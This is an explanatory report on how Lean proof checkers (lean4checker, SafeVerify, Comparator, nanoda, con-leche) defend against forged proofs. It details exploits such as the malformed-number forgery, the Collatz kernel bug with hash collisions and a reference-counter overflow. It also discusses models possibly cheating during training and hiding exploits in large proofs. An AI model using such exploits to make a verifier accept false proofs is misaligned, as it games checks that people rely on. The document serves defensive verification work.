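- `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal in a quotient type.

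If Lean's `#print axioms` command lists `sorryAx` for a theorem, the theorem's proof, or one it depends on, is incomplete. According to Voss's list in Rute's thread, this command would have exposed the false proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 obtained through a Lean bug.

A malicious author can defeat `#print axioms` in two ways. The command reads the environment without checking it, so it cannot detect Limperg's `falso`. It is also Lean syntax, and Carneiro noted in Limperg's thread that Lean 4 makes it easy to override what the command does.

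The tool lean4checker closes the gap that Limperg used. When Lean builds a project, it stores the declarations and proofs in binary `.olean` files. Sebastian Ullrich suggested a small program that loads these files and rechecks every declaration with the kernel, without running any of the author's metaprograms. Morrison had a prototype within a day. It rejected `falso` because the supposed proof did not have the type `False`. With `--fresh`, lean4checker also rechecks the imported files.

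Re-checking a proof with lean4checker does not reveal which axioms the proof uses. Carneiro pointed out in the 2023 discussion of native evaluation that a proof from a bad axiom can pass lean4checker without an error. The tool also has no independent record of what the author was supposed to prove, so it accepts a valid proof of an easier theorem under the right name.

GasStationManager's tool SafeVerify adds both checks. The *SafeVerify* documentation describes a comparison between two `.olean` files. The target file contains the required theorems with "sorry" in place of their proofs, and the submission is supposed to fill them in. SafeVerify does the following:

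1. It sends the declarations in both files through the kernel again, though not those in their imports.
2. It looks in the submission for every declaration in the target and requires the same name, kind and type. Finished definitions must also have the same body.
3. It rejects any submission that uses an axiom beyond the three standard ones.
4. It rejects definitions marked `unsafe`, a label for code that may break the rules of Lean's type system.

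Several proof competitions and websites have relied on SafeVerify, which has also checked some leaderboard submissions for PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. SafeVerify does not protect the computer while Lean compiles a submission, so its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps a program from reaching the rest of the system.

### The malformed number of January 2026

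*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed all of these checks. The axiom listing showed only `propext`, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file.

The forgery exploited the way Lean stores numbers. In the logic, a natural number is zero or the successor of another natural number, so it can't be negative. To save time, the kernel does not count successors and instead uses the computer's own arithmetic. Hanson's proof worked as follows:

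1. An `unsafe` function took a negative integer, about minus four billion, and relabelled it as a natural number without converting it. This produced an object in memory that no legitimate Lean definition can create.
2. A metaprogram put this object into a new definition, marked the definition as safe and sent it to the kernel, which accepted it.
3. The proof compared the malformed number with a very large ordinary number N. The kernel's fast arithmetic confirmed that the malformed number was not less than or equal to N, and also that it was not greater than N.
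4. No natural number can satisfy both claims, so the proof had its contradiction.

Unlike `falso`, the definition went through the kernel. Rechecking it did not help, because an `.olean` file is close to a direct copy of Lean's memory and preserved the malformed object exactly. lean4checker and SafeVerify loaded the object from the file, and the kernel made the same mistake again.

Comparator rejected the forgery because it first exports the proof to text. The export program wrote the malformed in-memory number as the digits 4294967296, from which Comparator built an ordinary positive number smaller than N. The claim that this number was not less than or equal to N was now false, so the proof failed. Comparator needed no specific check for this trick, since Lean's normal construction functions can produce any object that Comparator rebuilds from text.

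GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool already checked for `unsafe` definitions, but only after sending the declarations through the kernel, which silently dropped the `unsafe` ones. The fixed version checks for them before that step.

The repair blocks this forgery but leaves the larger weakness, which is that the program that loads an `.olean` file follows the file's pointers (references to places in memory) without checking them. Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, called the natural numbers "a red herring" in the same thread. He expected that a skilled attacker could write a file with false pointers and use it to gain control of the checker. He thought the only consistent defence was not to load `.olean` files from an untrusted source.

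The participants disagreed about whether Hanson had found a bug in the kernel. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with fast arithmetic should either make that arithmetic robust or leave it to the compiler. Böving answered that the kernel assumes well-formed input, as most programs do, and can't guard every memory access without becoming slow. Regardless of who should do the checking, users of lean4checker or the original SafeVerify would have accepted an invalid proof.

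Teams with less thorough checks were at least as vulnerable. A few days earlier, Rute (2025) had asked in *Does anyone use Comparator?* which projects used the new tool. Thomas Zhu replied that the team behind the theorem-proving model Seed-Prover used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. The team checked its benchmark results for error messages, "sorry" warnings and non-standard axioms, and for final submissions it also compared the proved statement with the original. Hanson's forgery would apparently have passed all of these checks.

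### How Comparator checks a submission

Comparator starts from two files. The user writes a challenge file with the theorem and the placeholder "sorry", and the untrusted author supplies a solution file. Böving gave this small example in Rute's thread:

```
-- Challenge.lean (from the user)
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry

-- Solution.lean (from the untrusted author)
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
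  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

A third file lists the theorems to check and the axioms that the solution may use. The *Comparator* documentation then describes these steps:

1. **Sandboxed build.** Comparator compiles each file inside landrun, a Linux sandbox. Code in the solution can read the file system, but it can write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, where Linux represents devices as files.
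2. **Export to text.** A separate program, lean4export, turns each compiled file into text. It also runs in the sandbox, so an attacker who takes control of it with a corrupted `.olean` file can only send bad text to Comparator.
3. **Comparison of statements.** Comparator takes every declaration that the challenge theorem uses, directly or through other declarations, and requires an identical one in the solution.
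4. **Comparison of axioms.** It collects all the axioms behind the solution's proof and rejects the solution if one is missing from the permitted list.
5. **Re-check.** It sends the exported declarations through Lean's kernel. If the user has turned on the option, the independent checker nanoda examines them as well.

Comparing the statements catches the redefined addition in Wieser's example, because the challenge refers to the standard instance for natural numbers and the solution refers to the hidden one. Comparator requires expressions to have the same written form, even when Lean can show them to be equal. This can cause it to reject an honest solution, but it gives an attacker fewer ways to cheat.

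Comparator's developers also appear to have closed a gap that Böving acknowledged before the release. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Joseph Myers asked about a solution that replaces Lean's prelude, the basic definitions that every file normally imports. Böving answered that Comparator would detect a change to any part that the challenge used, but that an attacker could in principle alter a part that only the solution used. According to the current documentation, the comparison always includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.

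The table below shows how each check handles the two forgeries. Trail of Bits report only the axiom listing, so the entries for SafeVerify and Comparator in the last column are inferred from the axioms each tool permits.

| Check | Malformed number (January 2026) | String slice (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Showed only a standard axiom | Shows the `native_decide` axiom |
| lean4checker | Accepted | Does not report axioms |
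| SafeVerify | Accepted until the repair | Should reject |
| Comparator | Rejected | Should reject with the standard list |

A user can undo the protection in the last row by permitting the axioms of `native_decide`. Böving warned that `native_decide` is then as exploitable as ever.

In October 2025, Böving measured 20 seconds on one processor core for the full check of a recent proof about an Erdős problem. That is acceptable for judging a final result, but he guessed that a training run would need an answer within about a second. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs. Some services therefore accept a weaker check. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* trusts the Lean environment for speed, and according to its documentation, a creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make invalid proofs look valid. Voss asked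 that any fast version of Comparator have a different name, so that nobody would confuse a pass from one with a pass from the other.

### What Comparator still trusts

A pass from Comparator is still conditional. The Lean manual and the tool's own documentation together name these assumptions:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- At least one of the kernels that examined the proof has no bug that the proof exploits.
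- Comparator's own code and the export program work correctly.
- The sandbox holds, which also requires a correct operating system and hardware.
- The challenge file, its imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy, and the challenge states what the user meant.
- Nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since its code could have changed the challenge file.

The last condition is awkward in practice. Boris Alexeev, who used AI systems to work on Erdős problems, objected in Jason Rute's thread that he often compiles parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished. Rute replied that an author may compile as often as necessary, as long as the challenge file is kept somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine. He also thought Comparator was worth using when these conditions did not hold, because almost no users or AI systems at the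 time could attack the challenge file. That judgement was about December 2025, and it becomes less safe as models get better at attacking computer systems.

The sandbox needs regular testing. The Comparator documentation prescribes a particular way of starting the program because landrun has a vulnerability that only a later version of Linux will fix. According to leanprover's security document for lean-eval, a public benchmark built on Comparator, landrun also runs without protection or warning on Linux systems that lack the necessary support. The benchmark therefore tests the sandbox before each evaluation. A dummy submission tries to write to five places, and only the write inside the build directory is allowed to succeed.

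The lean-eval team also tested an attack on the interval between the build and the export. Malicious code would start a background process during the build, wait for the build to finish and replace the compiled solution before the export program read it. The attack failed in May 2026 because the sandbox allowed the code to start only Lean. According to the document, this protection would disappear if a future version of Comparator allowed more programs.

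lean-eval also shows that a project can leave out one of the available protections. Its configuration turns nanoda off because of a problem with the way nanoda handles text strings, so a soundness bug in Lean's kernel could earn credit for a false proof.

The challenge file can allow a trivial answer without any attack. Some challenges leave a definition open for the solver to fill in, for example when the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition `Answer` and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The user expects `Answer` to be `True` or `False`, but a solver can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this because it compares only the type of an open definition. According to its documentation, such answers always need another reviewer.

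Many proofs arrive without a challenge file. Rute suggested extracting the theorem and its definitions from the finished solution, so that a person has only a short file to inspect. Böving called it a trap to generate this file automatically from an untrusted source. The two positions are compatible if a person reads the extracted file as carefully as if someone else had written it. Rute also proposed restating the theorem independently and using the submitted proof to prove the new version, which avoids the problem.

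### Can an interactive prover withstand an adversary?

The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that AI developers should not treat acceptance by a proof assistant as a reliable training signal. It gives three reasons:

- **Axioms.** A model may take the easiest route and use an axiom that defeats the purpose of the task. `Classical.choice`, for instance, can prove that an object exists without providing a way to compute it, which is useless to someone who wanted a working algorithm.
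- **Backdoors.** The proof assistant ACL2 has a command, `defttag`, that makes the user responsible for soundness, and the essay uses it to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean's metaprogramming offers similar opportunities.
- **Proofs of False.** The public bug tracker of the proof assistant Agda showed 74 closed and 9 open reports of proofs of `False`.

One commenter replied that the weakness was not fundamental. He believed that Lean lacked robustness because its developers had not prioritized it, and that the kernel had no known holes at the time.

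The January forgery supports part of this reply. The ordinary interface failed, but a stricter procedure using the same kernel rejected the proof. However, more work on the ordinary interface would probably not have been enough. Joachim Breitner observed in Limperg's thread that protection against malicious proofs seems impossible when an author's code can do anything, including replace the kernel with a tampered copy. Böving also described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users, and he thought its weaknesses against an adversary were "likely unfixable or very hard to fix".

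In 2023, Carneiro proposed treating a proof assistant as a "proof compiler" that translates a convenient language into low-level proofs but need not be trusted to produce correct ones. A small, separate program checks the output, in line with the de Bruijn criterion, so it does not matter if a metaprogram corrupts Lean's environment. Comparator follows this plan, as does Metamath Zero, a proof assistant for adversarial use that keeps trusted statements and untrusted proofs in separate files.

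A separate checker addresses the essay's three points to different degrees. It blocks backdoors of the kind the essay describes, because it compares the statement with a trusted copy and runs none of the author's code outside the sandbox. It handles axioms if the user chooses the permitted list carefully. `Classical.choice` is on the standard list, so a user who needs a computable result has to remove it. Proofs of `False` that come from bugs in the kernel itself remain a danger.

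In Hanson's thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich worried less about false theorems than about his own computer, because reading a Lean proof properly means opening it in an editor, which runs the author's code. Comparator's sandbox does not cover the editor, so it is safer to run Comparator before opening an untrusted proof. Even a proof that passes can contain code that harms the reader's computer.

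## Incident reports: a false proof that passed the Lean kernel

In July 2026, a forged proof exploited a soundness bug in Lean's kernel itself. Comparator rejected the malformed number from the January incident, but it did not protect against this bug unless the user also ran a second, up-to-date checker.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry" and relied on no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

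According to a post-mortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian excerpts, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` on 28 July and reported the bug as issue #14576, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean (2026) released the fix in version 4.32.2, dated the same day, and warned that the bug worked even against Comparator. Unlike the January forgery, this false proof survives the export to text, because the text format can express everything in it, and Comparator then passes it to the same faulty kernel.

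### An argument the kernel did not check

The bug concerned nested inductive types. A toy example shows where the check was missing:

```
structure Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | link : Tagged Chain 5 → Chain
```

A `Tagged α n` holds one value of type α. The number n is a phantom parameter, meaning it appears in the type's name but in none of its fields. `Chain` is a nested type because its second constructor, `link`, takes a `Chain` wrapped in `Tagged`.

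To check `Chain`, the kernel first removes the nesting by replacing `Tagged Chain 5` with an auxiliary type whose only field is a `Chain`. It then checks the two simpler types together. The 5 appears in neither type, so before the fix the kernel never checked it, and an author could replace it with text or a meaningless expression.

Ordinary source code cannot trigger this bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the argument before the kernel receives the declaration. An attacker has to use a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel.

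A bad argument can cause harm even if no value uses it, because once the kernel has accepted a declaration, later proofs can rely on its type, including the part that the kernel skipped. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a reduced version of the forgery, the bad argument was a malformed projection. A projection reads a field from a structure and specifies the type of structure it is meant for.

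Suppose a structure C has one field, which holds a proof of `False`, so nobody can build a C. Another structure, W, has one field, which holds a number. Consider the expression "the first field of C, read from w", where w is a W. Judged by its label, this expression is a proof of `False`, although w contains only a number. A kernel that checks the expression rejects it because w has the wrong type. In the forgery, an expression like this was in the phantom argument, so the kernel accepted the surrounding declaration without checking it.

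The author still had to get from that declaration to a finished proof, and VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the bug's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how. The kernel caches earlier results and finds them again using hashes, short numbers computed from expressions. The exploit padded two expressions until their hashes and approximate depths matched, which defeated the cache. The kernel then assigned a term the wrong type, which made `False` provable.

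### Why nanoda accepted the same file

Nanoda did check the phantom argument, but the week-old version that accepted Kumar's file had an unrelated bug and did not verify the structure name in a projection. The forgery combined the two defects by taking an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and putting it where Lean's kernel did not check it.

| Checker | Checks the phantom argument | Detects the wrong structure name | Verdict |
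|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | No | Never reaches it | Accepts |
| Nanoda, one week old | Yes | No | Accepts |
| Nanoda after its own fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

Two exploits in one file normally interfere with each other, but the part aimed at nanoda was invisible to Lean's kernel, so a single file could pass both checkers.

A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and nanoda's developer had fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

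The case is weak evidence that AI systems cheat without prompting. In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had yet to see an agent try to exploit Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

Lean4Lean had the same fault as Lean's kernel because Mario Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code. Running both would not have caught this forgery. De Moura concluded that independent checking still worked, since the forgery needed a separate bug in each program, but that users have to keep every checker up to date.

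### Conflicting accounts of the bug

Public descriptions of the bug differed on which versions were safe. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, and recommended a nightly build, a development version published daily. This advice was already out of date, because 4.32.2 is dated 28 July and de Moura also mentions new patch releases in his post-mortem. Brossard had tested version 4.31.0, which he called the latest stable release at the time of the exploit, although 4.32.1 had appeared on 22 July.

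VulnCheck's entry of 20 August, like the release note, lists 4.32.2 as safe and earlier versions as vulnerable. It also lists 4.33.0-rc1, a test version of the next release, as vulnerable despite its higher number. The finished 4.33.0 contains the fix.

The accounts also differ about the cause. Brossard blamed the kernel because it did not check the structure name in projections and relied on hashes that an attacker could make collide. VulnCheck lists both the projection problem and the unchecked argument, and describes the hash collision as a way to reach the flaw. Lean Kernel Arena treats the projection as "merely the payload" and the unchecked argument as the defect.

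The Arena's explanation fits the repair best. The note for 4.32.2 mentions only the phantom parameters, yet VulnCheck considers that version safe. In the notes for 4.33.0, Lean (2026) lists a later change that makes the kernel compare the names in projections, but describes it as hardening rather than a fix for a soundness bug. Brossard's explanation better describes what went wrong in nanoda.

Brossard's own demonstration used the bug to prove 0 = 1 without axioms. Leanchecker, which reruns Lean's kernel on a proof, did not expose the error. He advised organizations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs with a patched kernel, and warned that a malicious dependency could introduce a forged proof into someone else's project.

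### How much belongs in a kernel

In the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, objected more broadly to the amount of machinery in Lean's kernel, which has to handle inductive types and recursive functions directly. He wrote that he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Isabelle and HOL Light keep this machinery outside the kernel. A package builds each new data type from simpler ones and proves the type's properties through the kernel's basic rules, so a mistake in the package cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson thinks the designers of systems that store proofs as objects have been too ready to put everything in the kernel.

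Defenders of Lean's design answer that its users want functions the kernel can run. Storing every step of a computation as a chain of basic inferences could also make proofs enormous. These are good reasons for the kernel to evaluate functions, but they are less convincing for nested types, since the kernel already reduces these to simpler types before checking them. Issue #14576 arose in that reduction.

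The Lean developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that Breitner opened for discussion in January 2026, runs many checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs. It had 5 checkers in February and 36 by December. Breitner deliberately restricted it to exported text files, so it tests only whether a checker can tell valid proofs from invalid ones (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). Jason Rute had suggested adding attacks on the environment and the file system, but Breitner preferred to keep those separate.

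The reduced Collatz forgery is now one of the Arena's tests. In one published run, 15 of 19 entries rejected it, two gave no verdict, and two accepted it. The two that accepted it were an old version of Lean's kernel and an entry called "parse-only". Some of the 15 may not be independent, since names such as still-nanoda and sokonanoda suggest that several descend from nanoda, and they could have inherited its bugs.

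A more basic problem is that Lean has no complete written specification for checkers to follow. Breitner had little besides the official kernel to consult when deciding what a correct checker should do in unusual cases, and a programmer who copies the kernel's behaviour may copy its mistakes. Independently written checkers can also share faults. Lean (2026) reported in August that both the official kernel and nanoda had accepted another false proof.

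Another response, Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, comes close to what Paulson wanted by translating inductive types into simpler definitions. For instance, one can model a natural number as a list of identical tokens, where zero is the empty list and adding one adds a token. If every inductive type has such a model, a checker no longer has to rely on the complicated rules for inductive types. The Arena's entry for this approach rejects the Collatz forgery.

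The developers also built con-leche, a kernel with a proof of correctness, which De Moura (2026) introduced in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A proof of `False` has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one if the set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as written.

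To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. But the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so the guarantee also depends on that proof not exploiting a kernel bug.

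The command `lake check` now runs the official kernel on an exported project in a sandbox. Its `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

### The bet on a longer-lived forgery

The $256 bet that Max and Thomas announced in September 2026 asks whether a future forgery could last longer under examination than Kumar's did. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

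- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on the community's forum.
- Despite this attention, at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers that the proof is flawed.

The flaw may be a subtle bug in Lean or a statement whose actual meaning differs from its apparent one. The terms do not require Comparator's optional second checker, and they are somewhat unclear about when the 48 hours begin. Gopinathan's report came three days after the Collatz file was published, but some of that time may have passed before any expert looked at it.

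Max's best argument that a cheating model would also get past the experts is that human reviewers can miss exploits. Programmers already know how to write code whose behaviour is very hard to see, and a language model can hide a small exploit among millions of lines of legitimate work.

Thomas expects more kernel bugs and more cheating models, but thinks experts would expose a forgery quickly. Comparator's exported file contains no executable code, so an investigator can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every declaration. If the investigator writes the Collatz forgery's malformed declaration as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean, the elaborator reports an error. The investigator can automate this simple test for every declaration in a project.

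The argument is strong against kernel exploits, which must leave some abnormal object in the file. It is weaker against misformalization, since a well-formed definition can mean the wrong thing. Thomas concedes that his analysis reveals little about errors on the trusted side. He also agrees that a small exploit in a very large proof is much more worrying than one in a short file.

### Checking the Riemann proof

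A very large AI-written proof soon tested these defences. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function and determines how regularly the primes are distributed. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

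Alpöge did not publish a human-readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Confidence in the result therefore depended almost entirely on the Lean files.

Eight days earlier, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean": whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

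Alpöge used the formal statement already in Mathlib, which specialists in Lean and number theory had examined. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers. Tampering with Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function or the complex numbers could have changed its meaning. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by showing that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

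**Compilation.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of other people compiled the library too and got the same exported proof file. Their agreement matters because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. A misreported result on his page would have conflicted with theirs.

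Community members wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both confirmed that Alpöge's library proves this statement.

**Flaws in Lean.** Sutherland found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a repeat of the string-slicing forgery, whose bug was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version he used. Several kernels then examined the proof:

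| Checker | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, through leanchecker | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean4Lean | Compiled files | Accepted all, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Nanoda | Exported text | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Con-leche | Exported text | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| Con-ron | Exported text | Accepted, according to the joint statement |
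| Official kernel | Exported text | Accepted, according to the joint statement |

The runs on exported text are the stronger evidence, since no code from the proof can interfere with them.

The last row needs a qualification. According to the joint statement of 21 November, the official kernel was among the programs that had checked the export. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, states that as of his 22 November update, Sutherland had not finished his own run of this check or an end-to-end test. By then, nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export on his machines. Both accounts can be right, because many people were running checks at once.

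A false proof would have had to pass all these programs. Kumar's file passed two, but con-leche has a correctness proof, and con-ron has a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's logic also needs only to be consistent for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be reliable, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement that compares the sum of each whole number's divisors with an explicit bound. The correctness proof for con-leche guarantees this consistency relative to set theory. According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was about zero.

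That confidence is strongest for the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library has five main theorems, some of which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Con-leche matched all five with a challenge file, and several kernels accepted their proofs. However, the joint statement confirms the wording of only the classical hypothesis. The extended theorems also do not cover wider families of functions.

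Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thinks nobody fully understands it yet. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. The institute's president said the prize's rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

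## Deliberate bug hunts in provers, solvers and verifiers

Ramana Kumar published the Collatz forgery, but an attacker would have kept it secret, so developers and researchers search for such bugs themselves. Some ask a language model to construct a proof of `False`, while others run a tool on millions of generated inputs and look for wrong answers.

### Language models against proof checkers

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin, who founded an online collaboration on the busy beaver problem, had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers. He gave the model expert hints, and the search took about 72 hours of compute.

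| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| Nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |

These numbers are not a ranking of the systems, because the model got more helpful hints for some than for others. Suppose two checkers contain ten bugs each, and an expert tells the model which part of one checker has caused trouble before. The model will probably find more bugs in that checker, although the other is just as unsound. A fair comparison would need equally helpful hints and the same compute for every system, as well as several runs on each, since a model may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

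The count of zero for Lean's official kernel is weak evidence even about Lean, because the kernel probably already contained issue #14576, the bug behind the Collatz forgery.

The bugs found in nanoda and Lean4Lean matter because an attacker can combine such a bug with one in the official kernel, as Kumar's forgery did.

People used to find soundness bugs slowly. Around 2020, the developers of MetaRocq estimated that about one critical bug had been found per year in Rocq (then called Coq). Nobody reported any in the Lean 3 kernel. If each of Stérin's seven Rocq proofs uses a different bug, his search found about as many bugs as people had previously found in seven years.

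Rocq had not necessarily become less reliable. The older rate depended on how many people were looking for bugs and how hard they looked, and few had much reason to spend days trying to prove `False`. Counts also depend on what each project records, so Rocq's rate is hard to compare with the 83 reports of proofs of `False` on Agda's bug tracker.

### The Lean kernel bugs of summer 2026

Within six months of Stérin's search, people using newer models had found several bugs in Lean's official kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026), three days before Kumar published his forgery.

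Hulin's bug concerned free variables. To prove "if P, then Q", an author can write "let h be a proof of P" and then use h. Until the author closes the proof by adding "if P" to the conclusion, h is a free variable. A finished declaration must not contain a free variable, because it would then rest on an assumption missing from its statement. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0, the kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. The attack needs a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect users of Comparator.

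Lean 4.34.0, dated 14 September, fixed three more soundness issues. Lean (2026) credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. Each issue needs a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary Lean code would not trigger it.

One of the issues was in how the kernel stored the equalities it had found. Its equality test is sound but incomplete, so it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel merged expressions it had found equal into groups, so once a, b and c were in one group, it also treated a and c as equal.

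That extra "yes" was not false in itself, but it made the kernel's answer depend on which queries had come earlier. A crafted input used this to build a recursor, the rule for defining functions on a data type, whose stated type disagreed with how it computed, and `False` could be proved from the mismatch. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits for this issue.

Another issue let an author extract data from a proof, which Lean must prevent because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, one proof of "some number exists" can give 0 as the example and another can give 1. If an author could read the number out of each proof, they could prove that 0 = 1, because Lean treats the two proofs as equal.

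The kernel therefore has a guard that applies whenever a value is a proof of a proposition. But when the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the input, so the guard did not apply.

The last of Selsam's issues was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a program runs, and not in Lean's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so an attacker who created billions of references could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the overflow could cause the kernel to use an object after the runtime had freed it, and an attacker could turn this error into a proof of `False`.

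Nanoda protected against two of the three issues. It catches both exploits of the equality cache, and the counter overflow does not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime. However, it accepted the false proof that extracted data from a proposition. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that bug. A user who wanted protection against all three issues therefore needed at least two additional checkers.

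The 4.33.0 notes list five soundness bugs, among them Hulin's and #14576. Two of the five affected Comparator users who had not turned on a second checker. Including Selsam's three, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September. They also began to require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions contain bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

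It is unclear how all these discoveries began. Lean's developers attribute Selsam's finds to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. Max, one of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks OpenAI may have come across some of its reported bugs when models cheated during training.

The number of bugs found is also a poor guide to the number left. The overlap between separate searches would be more informative. If two teams each find ten bugs and five are the same, a standard estimate of the total is about 20 (10 × 10 / 5). If only one is the same, the estimate rises to 100. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. Two teams using similar language models would probably violate both assumptions, and their overlap would make the kernel look safer than it is.

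### How to test a solver without knowing the answer

SMT solvers contain far more code than a proof assistant's kernel. People usually look for bugs in them by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Random formulas are easy to generate, but knowing whether the solver's answer is correct is hard. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls this difficulty the oracle problem.

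Semantic fusion gets around the problem by building a new formula from two old ones whose answers are known. Donaldson gives an example with two formulas that numbers can easily satisfy:

```
x > 0 and x > 1        (true when x = 2)
y < 0 and y < 1        (true when y = -1)
```

The tester introduces a new variable z and intends it to equal x + y. Then x is the same as z − y, and y is the same as z − x, so the tester can replace some occurrences of x and y and join the results:

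```
x > 0 and z - y > 1 and z - x < 0 and y < 1
```

The new formula looks quite different from the old ones and mixes their variables, but x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 is still a solution. If a solver reports that no solution exists, it has a soundness bug.

For two formulas without solutions, the tester joins them with "or" and adds z = x + y as a condition. The condition is necessary. Start, for example, from the impossible formulas "x > 0 and x < 0" and "y > 1 and y < 1":

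```
(x > 0 and z - y < 0) or (z - x > 1 and y < 1)
```

The values x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 would make the first half true if the condition were left out. The condition requires z − y to equal x, so x would again have to be both positive and negative. The second half fails in the same way, so a solver that reports a solution is wrong.

A program verifier accepts a faulty program when its solver wrongly reports that no solution exists, whereas a wrongly reported solution only causes a false alarm about a correct program.

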